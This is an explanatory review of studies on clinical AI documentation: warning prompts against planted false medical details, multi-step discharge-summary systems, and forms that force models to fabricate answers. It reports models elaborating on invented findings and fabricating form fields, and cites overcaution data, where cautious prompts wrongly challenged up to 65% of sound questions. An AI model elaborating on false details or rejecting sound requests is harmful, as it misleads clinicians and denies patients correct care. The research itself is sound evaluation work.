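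Later work has adopted the study's method of grading errors more widely than its prompts. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, Nakano and Imura (2026) applied the method to 11 summaries drafted by a commercial service at a hospital in Kyoto. The service used a structured prompt with nine headings. Nine of the 11 drafts had at least one error, and the two reviewers counted 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, but only one omission.

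The rate of 1.7 hallucinations per document is about four times the average at Tortus. This is little evidence about the quality of either prompt, because these summaries were in Japanese and drew on hospital records rather than short consultations. The count of one omission may be too low. Nakano and Imura checked each statement in the draft against the patient's record, which is a good way to find hallucinations but makes omissions easy to miss. At Tortus, reviewers also checked the source sentence by sentence, and they found nine times as many omissions as hallucinations.

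## Warning prompts when the input contains a false detail

A note can match its source and still be wrong, because the source may contain a misheard drug name or an old mistake that staff have copied from one visit to the next. Telling a model to use only information from the source does not help with such mistakes.

A model can also make the mistake worse by building on it. If a record mentions a test that does not exist, the model may interpret the result and recommend treatment. The mistake is then harder to spot because it comes with a plausible explanation.

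Two easy remedies are to warn the model that its input may contain errors and to set the temperature to zero so that it always chooses the most probable next word.

### Planting one invented detail in each case

Mahmud Omar and colleagues, at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, tested both remedies in a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), they gave six language models 300 physician-designed vignettes (brief patient cases), each containing one invented detail, such as a test, a sign or a disease. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives the examples of a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Running every vignette once on each model under three conditions (default settings, a warning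 and temperature zero) gives 5,400 replies.

A reply failed if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or did not mention it. Omar and colleagues call the failures hallucinations, but "elaboration" is a clearer name because a model that merely repeats a false detail is being faithful to its source.

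At default settings, the models elaborated on the invented detail in an average of 66% of cases. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced this to 44%, while setting the temperature to zero made no real difference. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23% with the warning. This implies that the other five models averaged about 69% without the warning and 48% with it. The worst, a distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one), elaborated on the detail in more than 80% of cases by default.

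The warning cut average errors by a third and GPT-4o's errors by more than half, though Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes one of the researchers as saying that it cut errors "nearly in half".

### Why temperature zero makes little difference

The temperature adjusts the probability that the model gives each possible next word. If *p* is a word's probability at temperature 1, then at temperature *T*:

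*new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ the sum of p^(1/T) over all possible words*

Suppose a model is about to either explain the "cardiac spiral sign" or question it, and treat each option as a single word for simplicity. With invented starting probabilities, the formula gives:

| Temperature | Chance of explaining the sign, no warning | Chance of explaining the sign, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 35% |
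| 0.5 | 84% | 22% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model more consistently give its most likely response. Without the warning, that response in some vignettes is to accept the invented detail, so a lower temperature makes the error more frequent. A low temperature helps in vignettes where the model is more likely to question the detail. Over 300 vignettes, the gains and losses can roughly cancel out.

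A warning changes the text from which the model calculates its probabilities, so it can change which answer is most likely, but it doesn't always. If the warning had only reduced the chance of an explanation from 70% to 55%, it would have helped at temperature 1 but made no difference at temperature zero.

The same reasoning applies to notes written from an accurate source. GPT-4 ran at temperature zero in the Tortus experiments and still hallucinated.

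### One vignette and three replies

In an invented case that uses one of the study's planted terms, a 24-year-old man has chest pain after repeated vomiting. His doctor hears a crunching sound in time with his heartbeat and records "Hamman's sign". His ultrasound report mentions a "cardiac spiral sign".

Hamman's sign is rare but real. It suggests that air has leaked into the space around the heart, and after vomiting the cause may be a torn oesophagus, which can be fatal. The cardiac spiral sign does not exist. A model might reply in any of these ways:

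| Reply | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The cardiac spiral sign indicates a tear in the aorta, so the patient needs treatment for that | Directs the doctor to the wrong disease |
| Warned | "Cardiac spiral sign" is not a recognised finding, so someone should check the scan report. Hamman's sign after vomiting may mean a torn oesophagus and needs urgent investigation | Catches the mistake and keeps the real clue |
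| Over-cautious | Neither sign is a recognised finding, so the doctor should disregard both | Catches the mistake and discards the real clue |

Under the study's scoring rule, the second and third replies both pass. Every vignette contained an invented detail and the score depended only on that detail, so a model that called every detail doubtful would have scored perfectly. The study can therefore show how much a warning helps, but not how often it makes a model reject something true.

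The rule would also pass a reply that ignored the spiral sign. That may be acceptable when answering a question, but it is risky in a clinical note because the clinician would not learn that the scan report contains something odd. A drafting system should probably keep the source's wording and flag it for the clinician to check.

### What a warning costs

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of caution. They used language models to write questions in the voice of cancer patients and their relatives, and physicians checked them. Of these questions, 585 contained a false assumption. In one, a relative asks how a man with colorectal cancer can manage his social life with a permanent colostomy bag, although many patients never need a permanent one. Another 150 questions contained no false assumption.

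The researchers added precautionary instructions to the prompt and refined them with GEPA, a method that improves prompts automatically. They also tested MDAgents, a system in which several copies of a model discuss a case, with and without an extra agent watching for false assumptions. The table includes scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to show the effect on ordinary answers:

| System | Version | False assumptions corrected | Sound questions wrongly challenged | MedQA score |
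|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | 12% | 12% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | Cautious prompt | 68% | 41% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain | 41% | 4% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cautious prompt | 88% | 32% | 85% |
| MDAgents with GPT-4o | Plain | 2% | 10% | 89% |
| MDAgents with GPT-4o | Extra agent | 81% | 65% | 86% |

The cautious prompts also lowered both models' scores on four other medical tests. Across all five tests, scores fell by an average of about 10% of their original value. The extra agent lowered these scores less, but it challenged nearly two thirds of the sound questions.

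Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common false details are. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro receives 1,000 questions at the rates in the table:

| Questions with a false assumption | Extra corrections from the cautious prompt | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 277 |
| 300 | 141 | 196 |

In the first case, a clinician would get about 59 extra false alarms for each extra correction, and would probably soon ignore all the alarms. In the second, the clinician would get about 1.4 extra false alarms per extra correction, which could well be acceptable if the mistakes are dangerous.

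These figures are rough, and they probably overstate how often false alarms would occur in ordinary use, because language models had already wrongly flagged all 150 of the sound questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper's text gives figures (80% corrected and 41% wrongly challenged) that differ from those in its table. A later version of the paper leaves the experiment out.

Omar and colleagues' one-line warning was also much simpler than an optimised prompt, and may have fewer drawbacks. Nobody appears to have measured how often such a warning makes a model reject a rare but real finding like Hamman's sign. A hospital could measure this cheaply by running two versions of each vignette, one with an invented sign and one with a rare real sign, and counting the errors on both.

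Readers may miss even a correct warning. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians examined ten replies in which GPT-5 had addressed a patient's false assumption. In three, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text, and the rest was mostly the information the patient had asked for. Readers could also miss a flag in a clinical note if it is one sentence in a long paragraph.

### Tests on newer models

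Models have improved since Omar and colleagues' study, but the failure persists. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontics questions to five models in May and June 2026, all at temperature zero. Forty-five of the questions contained an invented detail, such as a bracket system or a measurement. Only 50 of the 225 replies to these questions (22%) expressed any uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed it most often, in 42.2% of its replies, and Llama 3.3 70B least often, in 8.9%.

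These figures are not directly comparable with the 66% from 2025. Allaf and Ozcan detected uncertainty with a list of 36 phrasing patterns, which could miss a reply that flatly denied that the bracket system existed, and they included no warning in the prompt. Still, their results suggest that temperature zero does not protect against false details and that the problem was not confined to the models of 2025.

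The rate also depends heavily on how plausible the false detail is. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on requests for computer code. When a request named a plausible but nonexistent package for the npm software library, the models went along with it 94% of the time, and the largest models did so 87% of the time. When a request misspelled the name of a real package, the models produced a fabrication only 14% of the time. A planted-falsehood test can therefore give very different rates depending on which false details its designers choose.

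Newer work also supports short reminders, although for a different failure. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports on a Mount Sinai experiment in which 20 models received unsafe clinical instructions. Brief reminders to verify or escalate reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The relative fall of 39% is similar to the one-third fall in the 2025 study. But these models had to refuse unsafe instructions rather than notice a false fact, and they chose from a list of actions instead of writing text.

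The same experiment shows why one successful test proves little. The researchers ran each case ten times under the same conditions, and in about a fifth of these sets of ten, the model's answers fell into more than one category. Some sets included both safe and potentially harmful choices.

None of these medical studies tests a one-line warning about false details on the flagship models of late 2026, so the rates of 66% and 44% should not be used to predict how a current product will behave. The findings more likely to last are that a warning can reduce elaboration on false details without eliminating it, and that setting the temperature to zero is not a substitute for a warning.

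Invented medical terms are also easier to catch than many real mistakes. A model can recognise that "cardiac spiral sign" appears in no textbook, but a wrong dose or someone else's allergy looks ordinary. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues added one false recommendation to each of a set of real discharge summaries. The false advice in one summary was to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Several of the nine models tested accepted it, even though this was at least a mistake that general medical knowledge could have exposed.

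In *MedDialBench* (2026), a simulated patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, rigidity and confusion. The patient also invented a severe headache and a sore neck, and four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. Both symptoms are common and fit the fever, so a general warning probably does little to help a model identify them as false. Catching that kind of mistake usually takes a second source, such as the original recording, a pharmacy record or another conversation with the patient.

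## Writing hospital summaries in several steps

Hospital doctors usually write a progress note on each patient every day, and dietitians, therapists and other staff add their own, so even a short stay can produce a dozen notes. When the patient leaves, a doctor condenses them into a discharge summary for whoever provides care next. Its main part is the hospital course, an account of what happened during the stay. A language model can write this account from all the notes in a single step, or software can have it process the notes in stages.

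Splitting the task does not always help. At Tortus, GPT-4 wrote much worse notes when it first reduced the consultation to a list of facts. Researchers at Stanford University built MedAgentBrief, a system that drafts hospital courses and divides the work differently. They have tested it on old records and on a working ward.

### How MedAgentBrief builds a summary

Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe three steps:

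1. The model writes a first draft from two documents, the admission note (the patient's history and first examination) and the last progress note.
2. It reads the remaining progress notes one at a time, in chronological order. For each note, a prompt tells it to find the important medical information, work this into the draft, and tag each new statement with the name of the note it came from.
3. It checks the summary for claims that the notes do not support and removes or corrects them. The system then turns each tag into a citation that opens the source note.

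The first draft covers the beginning and end of the stay, and the second step fills in the middle one note at a time. The model reads each note in its original wording, so it doesn't depend on an earlier step having extracted the right facts. It is also less likely to overlook something in one new note than in a dozen read together.

This order creates a risk because the model reads older notes after it has described the patient's final condition, and it may mistake them for corrections. If the draft says the patient is taking oral antibiotics and a note from the second day says the antibiotics are intravenous, the model has to treat the note as describing an earlier stage of the treatment.

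The finished text has a one-line summary, a short narrative and a section on each medical problem. In the *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary*, which describes a man with gastrointestinal bleeding and substance withdrawal, each problem has headings such as test results, treatment, current status and pending issues. Citations appear after seven passages, and a single one follows the whole 11-sentence narrative. Each citation opens an entire note, so a doctor checking a statement still has to find the relevant line. The model also writes the citations itself, so it may cite a note that the statement didn't come from.

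This process takes many more model calls than a single prompt. Patients in Stanford's offline test had a median of 12 progress notes. For a patient with 12 notes, the system makes about 13 calls: one for the draft, 11 for the other notes and one for the check.

### Testing the summaries against 90 key facts

Grolleau and colleagues tested MedAgentBrief offline on 30 patients drawn at random from Stanford's general medicine admissions of 2 to 14 days between January 2023 and June 2024. They compared it with a single prompt that gave the same model all of a patient's notes at once.

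For each patient, senior physicians read the doctor's original discharge summary and chose three facts that a good summary must contain. A language model could suggest candidates, which the physicians could edit or discard. Of the 90 facts, 46 concerned a diagnosis, 36 a change in treatment, 5 a follow-up action and 3 something else. One fact, for example, was that a patient was due back the next week to have a small skin cancer removed from the cheek.

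A jury of ten language models then decided by majority vote whether each summary contained each fact. To test the jury's reliability, seven physicians independently made the same decisions for 60 of the summaries, half written with GPT-4o and half with DeepSeek-R1. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the jury's agreement with the physicians' majority vote was 0.81 on the GPT-4o summaries and 0.75 on the DeepSeek-R1 summaries. Each physician's agreement with the other six averaged 0.67 on the GPT-4o summaries. The jury was therefore about as good as one physician, and possibly better, at deciding whether a fact was present. A cheaper jury of three models also met the study's standard.

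GPT-4o's summaries contained 48% of the key facts with a single prompt and 65% with the MedAgentBrief workflow. The workflow added about 15 of the 90 facts, but more than 30 were still missing. It also raised the score of every other model in the test, though it cost more and took longer in each case.

With only 90 facts, the size of the gain is uncertain. If the facts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's improvement would be about 3 to 31 percentage points. All the models improved, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but they were tested on the same 30 patients, so their results aren't independent.

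A score of 100% may also have been impossible, because the physicians took the key facts from finished discharge summaries, which often contain information that the earlier notes lack. This affects both methods equally, so it doesn't undermine the comparison.

Checking each summary for three facts about the patient measures omission far better than hallucination. A summary that contained all three facts and ten invented ones would score 100%, unless an invented fact contradicted one of the three. Removing a false claim in the third step would therefore not usually raise the score, but removing one of the three facts by mistake would lower it.

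The jury found contradictions of the key facts at rates of 10% to 25%, depending on the model and the method. In one case, a patient had switched from the blood thinner fondaparinux to another, apixaban, but the summary said only that the patient had started apixaban. A doctor who read it later would not learn that the patient had already been taking a blood thinner, and so would have no reason to ask why it was stopped. The seven physicians judged only whether facts were present, so their agreement with the jury does not validate these contradiction rates.

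The test also can't show how much each step contributed, because Grolleau and colleagues compared only the whole workflow with the single prompt. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes tests of another multi-stage clinical summariser with parts removed one at a time, and reports that correction after drafting accounted for an important part of the improvement.

### Ten weeks on a hospital ward

The Stanford team then tried the system in practice with 11 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in caring for inpatients) in a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital in Redwood City, California, between 1 August and 11 October 2025. The team published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, each doctor received an email every morning with new drafts for their patients and could use, edit or ignore them.

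The model was now Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote the drafts overnight, so the delay from the extra steps mattered little. It wrote a new draft for each patient every day because nobody knew exactly when a patient would leave. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* gives totals of 1,274 drafts and 384 discharges, or about 3.3 drafts per discharge. Physicians used AI text in the final summary for 219 of the discharges (57%).

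They gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2.

The low figure for hallucinations excludes inaccuracies, as it did in the San Francisco study. With inaccuracies included, up to 22% of drafts could contain a statement the source did not support. The share may be somewhat lower, since some inaccuracies could be mistakes copied from the notes. The rate for hallucinations alone is also uncertain, because 2 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

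Physicians also gave feedback mostly on drafts they had used. They commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used and 12 of the 165 they did not. If they tended to reject the worst drafts, the error rates across all discharges were higher than reported.

Physicians judged that 88 of the 100 drafts had no potential for harm if nobody edited them. Another 11 could have caused mild harm, which they thought unlikely in nine cases, and one was likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford University's article gives 21 cases of possible mild harm, but that would bring the total to 110 drafts.

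In the moderate case, the draft said that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral antibiotics were given to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Everything in the draft was true, but a reader could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Two independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

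epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), a synopsis of the paper, gives several reasons for the missing information. Some events happened after the overnight draft. Some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the clinical notes, where the system did not look. In other cases the model had the information but did not recognise that it mattered. Only the last of these is a failure of the model's judgement, and a better prompt would do nothing for the other two. A hospital would need to run the system again just before discharge and give it access to the results.

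The paper's description of the omissions, quoted by TechTarget, includes details that the draft mentioned but with too little emphasis. A strict definition of omission would exclude these. The paper also notes that physicians could identify the omissions on review. This is reassuring about the omissions that were counted, but the count could not include any that nobody noticed. Similarly, epocrates says that physicians reported no citation errors, which is good evidence only if they opened the citations.

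The system saved little time. Of seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, five spent up to 2.9 minutes less on each summary and two spent up to 1.5 minutes more. Yet about two thirds of physicians thought they had saved time, and nearly a third estimated saving more than 15 minutes per summary. The researchers suggest that correcting a draft feels easier than starting from nothing. Average burnout scores also fell, from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although two of the ten physicians who completed both surveys reported more burnout.

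The study had no control group, so the drop in burnout could have other causes. Without one, the study also cannot show whether MedAgentBrief omitted more than the physicians would have, or whether a single prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done as well.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared a different AI system with physicians. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital without knowing which were AI-generated. The median score for completeness was 4.5 out of 5 for the AI summaries and 5 for the physicians'. Correctness was similar, and the AI summaries were more concise. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones.

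The advantage may depend on what reviewers have to do. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised hospital courses from 100 admissions until they met a quality standard. They changed an average of 31.5% of each AI version and 44.8% of each physician's version. However, according to the abstract, the AI versions contained more confabulations (invented content), which are among the hardest errors to notice.

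MedAgentBrief stayed in use for six months after the pilot. Stanford switched it off in April 2026, before the supplier of its electronic records introduced a similar tool. The pilot's error rates are weak evidence of that tool's accuracy, because the new tool may use a different model and different steps.

### Rewriting long notes in chunks

A simpler way to divide the work is to cut a long document into pieces and process each one separately. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, tested this on rewriting, where the new text should keep everything in the original. Omissions are easier to count in a rewrite than in a summary, which has to leave out most of the original.

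Three small models with downloadable weights reworded notes from the MIMIC databases. In one version, the model received the whole note. In the other, software cut the note into chunks of about 150 words without splitting sentences, and the model rewrote the chunks one by one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then broke the original and rewritten notes into separate facts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the original supported each fact in the rewrite and whether the rewrite supported each fact in the original.

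The researchers checked notes from two of the models this way. These are the results for notes of more than 2,000 words. The last column is an estimate from the precision and the number of facts:

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | Facts per rewritten note | Unsupported facts per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Whole note | 90.4% | 30.9% | 101 | About 10 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Chunks | 86.8% | 79.4% | 297 | About 39 |
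| Mistral 7B | Whole note | 95.9% | 71.9% | 186 | About 8 |
| Mistral 7B | Chunks | 93.8% | 77.9% | 251 | About 16 |

Chunking raised recall and lowered precision for both models, but to very different degrees. Llama had lost more than two thirds of the original's facts when it rewrote whole notes, so it had much more to recover. Mistral had kept most of them, and its recall rose by only six percentage points.

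Because the rewritten notes were longer as well as slightly less precise, the number of unsupported facts doubled for Mistral and roughly quadrupled for Llama. Each model's notes also gained six or seven supported facts for every extra unsupported one. That may be worthwhile for a research database, where software can handle some noise. It is less attractive for a clinical note, because a doctor would have to find 39 unsupported statements among nearly 300.

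Recall improves because a model tends to compress a long text when rewriting it, but when given only 150 words, it writes a sentence for nearly everything. Precision falls because a chunk can lose the context needed to interpret it. For example, one chunk might end with a family history heading and a line about the mother's stroke, and the next might begin "also had breast cancer at 45". A model that sees only the second chunk may well write that the patient had breast cancer.

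The evidence for the gain in recall is much stronger than the evidence for the loss of precision. The table's figures come from only five discharge summaries, because checking a single pair of notes could take more than 500 calls to Gemini. But Liu and colleagues also trained software to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from about 122,000 patients, using either the original notes or rewritten ones. The software has to choose among nearly 8,000 codes, so it needs fine detail. Its score was 4% to 10% lower with notes that a model had rewritten all at once, and chunking closed much of that gap. No test of similar size supports the precision figures.

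All the models were small, and a leading model of late 2026 would probably lose less from a long note. The researchers argue that the difference may be smaller than expected, since two somewhat larger models gave similar results, but they tested no leading commercial models.

MedAgentBrief's second step resembles chunking, but two differences should keep precision from falling. Each piece is a complete note, so headings stay with their contents, and the model also receives the draft, which describes what has happened to the patient so far.

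Repeatedly revising the draft is a weakness, though. Liu and colleagues had models rewrite their own output five times, and the scores for diagnosis codes gradually fell. The model in MedAgentBrief may revise a summary 11 times, with only the newest note for reference. The rise in key facts suggests that repeated revision does not usually remove the most important information, but a test with three facts per patient would not detect the gradual loss of smaller details.

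### Summarising by topic

Boll, Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DistillNote*, divided the task by topic instead of by length. They made 64,734 admission notes by cutting MIMIC discharge summaries down to what a doctor would know at admission. In the one-step version, a model summarised the note with a single prompt. In the section-by-section version, it read the whole note four times, with separate prompts for the main complaint, the medical history, the examination findings, and the social and family background. Software then joined the four answers. For a third, "distilled" version, the model condensed the joined text.

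To measure how much useful information each version kept, the researchers trained three models to identify patients with heart failure from either the full notes or the summaries. The score below is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with heart failure above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Text | Average length | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 words | 0.939 |
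| One-step summary | 262 words | 0.927 |
| Section-by-section summary | 195 words | 0.921 |
| Distilled summary | 87 words | 0.900 |

The summaries kept most of the information needed for this task. The paper's abstract describes the distilled version as about 20 times smaller than the original, but judging by the average lengths, it is less than five times smaller.

Summaries written section by section were shorter than those written in one step and slightly less useful for prediction. Two clinicians compared pairs of summaries without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the one-step version to the section-by-section version for relevance in 8 of 12 comparisons, and to the distilled version in 9 of 12. With so few comparisons, 8 of 12 is close to an even split.

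The results probably differ from those of the chunking study because each call had a different writing task. A model that rewrites a chunk has to reproduce all of it, while a model that summarises one topic can leave details out. Information that fits none of the four topics may also be lost. Splitting a task therefore seems to reduce omissions when it makes the model cover each part of the source, not simply because it adds more calls.

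An LLM judge gave the distilled summaries the best scores for avoiding fabrication, which is expected because they were the shortest. Boll and colleagues did not compare them with one-step summaries of the same length, so the scores do not show that condensing in two stages makes a model less likely to fabricate.

Heart failure is also an easy test because many parts of a note point to it, such as breathlessness, swollen legs and the patient's drugs. A summary can omit several of these and still support the right answer. An allergy may appear only once, so a single omission can remove it from the summary. Similarly, in the rewriting study, predictions of death in hospital and of readmission stayed about as accurate with rewritten notes, but the assignment of detailed diagnosis codes got worse.

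### How AI-written notes affect the next summary

A fuller note protects against omission but leaves more to read, and the next reader is increasingly another model. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, studied what happens when a model summarises a record that already contains AI-written notes.

The researchers took 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, whose notes date from before language models. They had the model Qwen3.8-27B summarize the notes so far, and inserted them at various points until the summaries made up between 5% and 50% of the record. A second model then read the record and wrote the hospital course. For comparison, the researchers inserted the same amount of text at the same points, using either text copied from earlier human notes or general boilerplate.

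With Gemma-4-26B as the second model, these were the differences between records with AI summaries and records with copied problem lists and plans:

| Measure | 10% of the record inserted | 25% inserted | 50% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the hospital course, as a share of the doctor's version | +6.1 points | +13.0 points | +17.2 points |
| Claims in the hospital course | +2.0 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
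| Share of claims that the doctor's version supports | −1.2 points | −3.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Share of claims that contradict the doctor's version | −0.1 points | −0.3 points | +0.6 points |

The hospital courses became longer, and less of their content matched what the doctor had written. The judge compared them with the doctor's summary, not the record, so most of the additional claims were probably not false. The share of contradictions hardly changed. The AI notes seem mainly to have made the next model less selective.

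The effect was modest but consistent. The researchers put it at about half the difference between two summaries that the same model writes from the same record. All seven models they tested scored lower on word overlap with the doctor's version when the record contained AI summaries than when it contained copied text.

A further control shows that the problem came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their wording. When Qwen rephrased the copied notes without changing their content, the later summaries were nearly the same as with the originals. The prompt for the AI summaries had asked for about 200 words and told the model to add more supporting detail if needed to reach that length. A detail that appears once in the original record and again in several summaries may look more important than it is. If so, shorter AI notes with stricter limits on detail would do less damage,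 but the study did not test any.

The second experiment measured how often models carried a possible diagnosis into the hospital course. Qwen reworded a passage from a human note and added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record, describing it as possible or not yet excluded. The control record contained the same reworded passage without the diagnosis. Gemma-4-26B included the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Among five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for conditions that often accompany the main illness and from 2.5% to 23.9% for those that rarely do.

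The models almost never turned a possible diagnosis into a confirmed one. Their prompt told them to write only from the notes and to keep any uncertainty as the notes expressed it. Following these instructions may be why the two models rated most accurate passed on the most unfounded diagnoses. General quality scores for the summaries did not reveal the problem.

A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and found that only 14 of the added diagnoses were really unsupported. Some of the others were reasonable given the rest of the record. Seven of the 14 had reached the later summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had chosen half of the 24 pairs from cases where the diagnosis had spread, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often unsupported diagnoses reach the later summary.

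Results may differ with real records, because the inserted notes were artificial and each AI summary drew only on the original notes, not on earlier AI summaries. The study therefore does not show whether the effects build up over several rounds.

Checking a draft against the record, as MedAgentBrief does in its third step, would not remove an unfounded diagnosis of this kind, because the record now contains it. The system would also supply a citation for it. To judge the diagnosis, a doctor would need to know that a model wrote the cited passage, and whether anyone who examined the patient suspected the condition.

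## Output forms that demand an answer

A model that fills separate fields in a patient's record, such as an allergy status, a list of medications or a diagnosis code, has to return a completed form instead of prose. In prose, it can write that nobody asked the patient about smoking. If a form offers only "never", "former" and "current", the model has to pick one to complete it.

### Two ways to impose a schema

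Developers often describe such a form in JSON Schema, a notation with a keyword for each kind of rule. For example, `required` names the fields that the output must contain, `enum` lists the values a field may take, and `minItems` sets the minimum number of entries in a list.

One way to impose a schema is to paste it into the prompt and check the reply. If the reply breaks a rule, software sends the error message back to the model and asks it to try again. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) recorded 3,997 attempts by nine models, of which 28.2% failed the check. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for more than three quarters of the failures, mostly because it wrapped its answers in formatting marks. With up to three retries per step, 948 of 973 runs finished. Verma checked only whether replies fitted the schema, so a finished run could still contain false answers.

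The other way is constrained decoding, which acts while the model is writing. At each step, software sets the probability of any word that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest:

*new probability = p ÷ the sum of p over all permitted words*

Suppose a transcript never mentions smoking, and treat each possible answer as a single word for simplicity. With invented starting probabilities, the formula gives:

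| Answer | No schema | Schema with three values | Schema with "not mentioned" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 90% | Not permitted | 90% |
| Never | 7% | 70% | 7% |
| Former | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Current | 1% | 10% | 1% |

With only three permitted values, the model writes "never" 70% of the time, or every time at temperature zero. The finished form does not show that the model had given a different answer a much higher probability.

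Constrained decoding is harmless under one condition, which Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, set out in a short proof. With the same prompt and the same prior reasoning, the schema changes the chance of a correct answer as follows:

*chance with the schema = chance without it ÷ Z*

Z is the total probability of the permitted words at each step towards the correct answer, multiplied across all the steps. Z can't exceed 1, so the chance of a correct answer can't fall. For example, if a patient has given up smoking and the model might write either "former" or "ex-smoker", the schema restricts it to the word that the record system accepts. But the proof holds only if the schema permits the correct answer. In the earlier smoking example it doesn't, and the chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to zero.

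Vendors' guarantees cover only the form of the output. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, the feature stops a model from omitting a required field or choosing a value outside the list of allowed values. A false answer can still meet both requirements, such as "never" where that is an allowed value. When OpenAI launched the feature in August 2024, the programmer Simon Willison noted that a schema had to list every field as required. A developer who wanted to let the model leave a field blank therefore had to allow an empty value in it.

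### One question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when a form has no place for the correct answer. Usman wrote 40 social media posts, each with counts of likes and replies (12,400 and 870 in one case) but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting, which nobody could know from the counts.

Each model answered in three formats. The first was a few sentences of prose. The second was a form in which every field had an escape value, either "insufficient evidence" or null. The third was a form with no escape values, and its required fields included a fixed choice of sentiment, a list of themes with a minimum length and a representative reaction. Any specific answer was a fabrication, so a simple program could score the forms. An LLM judge scored the prose.

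These are the shares of trials in which each model fabricated an answer. Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run:

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B (open-weight) | 88% | 60% | 100% |
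| Eight other open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. When it answered in prose, it wrote in 39 of 40 trials that there was no information about the replies. When it had to fill in required fields, it described the mood of the replies and listed their themes in all 40 trials. The input and the question were the same, so the format caused the difference.

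Ten of the thirteen models fabricated every time with required fields, but most of them did so nearly as often in prose. The average rate across all thirteen rose only from 75% in prose to 85% with required fields. Usman's claim that the form itself causes hallucination therefore fits GPT-5.5 much better than the small open-weight models, whose rates in prose were already too high to rise much.

The escape value mainly helped models that were already careful. GPT-5.5 used it in every trial and Opus in 91%, while Sonnet used it in only 10%. Among the nine open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B used it in 40% of trials and the other eight in 8% or fewer, although Usman writes that all nine ignored it.

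Usman also ran five open-weight models under constrained decoding that permitted the escape value. In 203 trials, the models never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, but they used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. In a typical form, a model labelled the reaction positive, listed three themes, quoted an invented comment, and then gave "insufficient evidence" for the controversy.

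These models could evidently produce the escape value, so a technical fault doesn't explain its absence elsewhere. Usman concludes that they use it only where they can do so and still give an answer. They may also have treated controversy as harder than sentiment to guess from a count of likes, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

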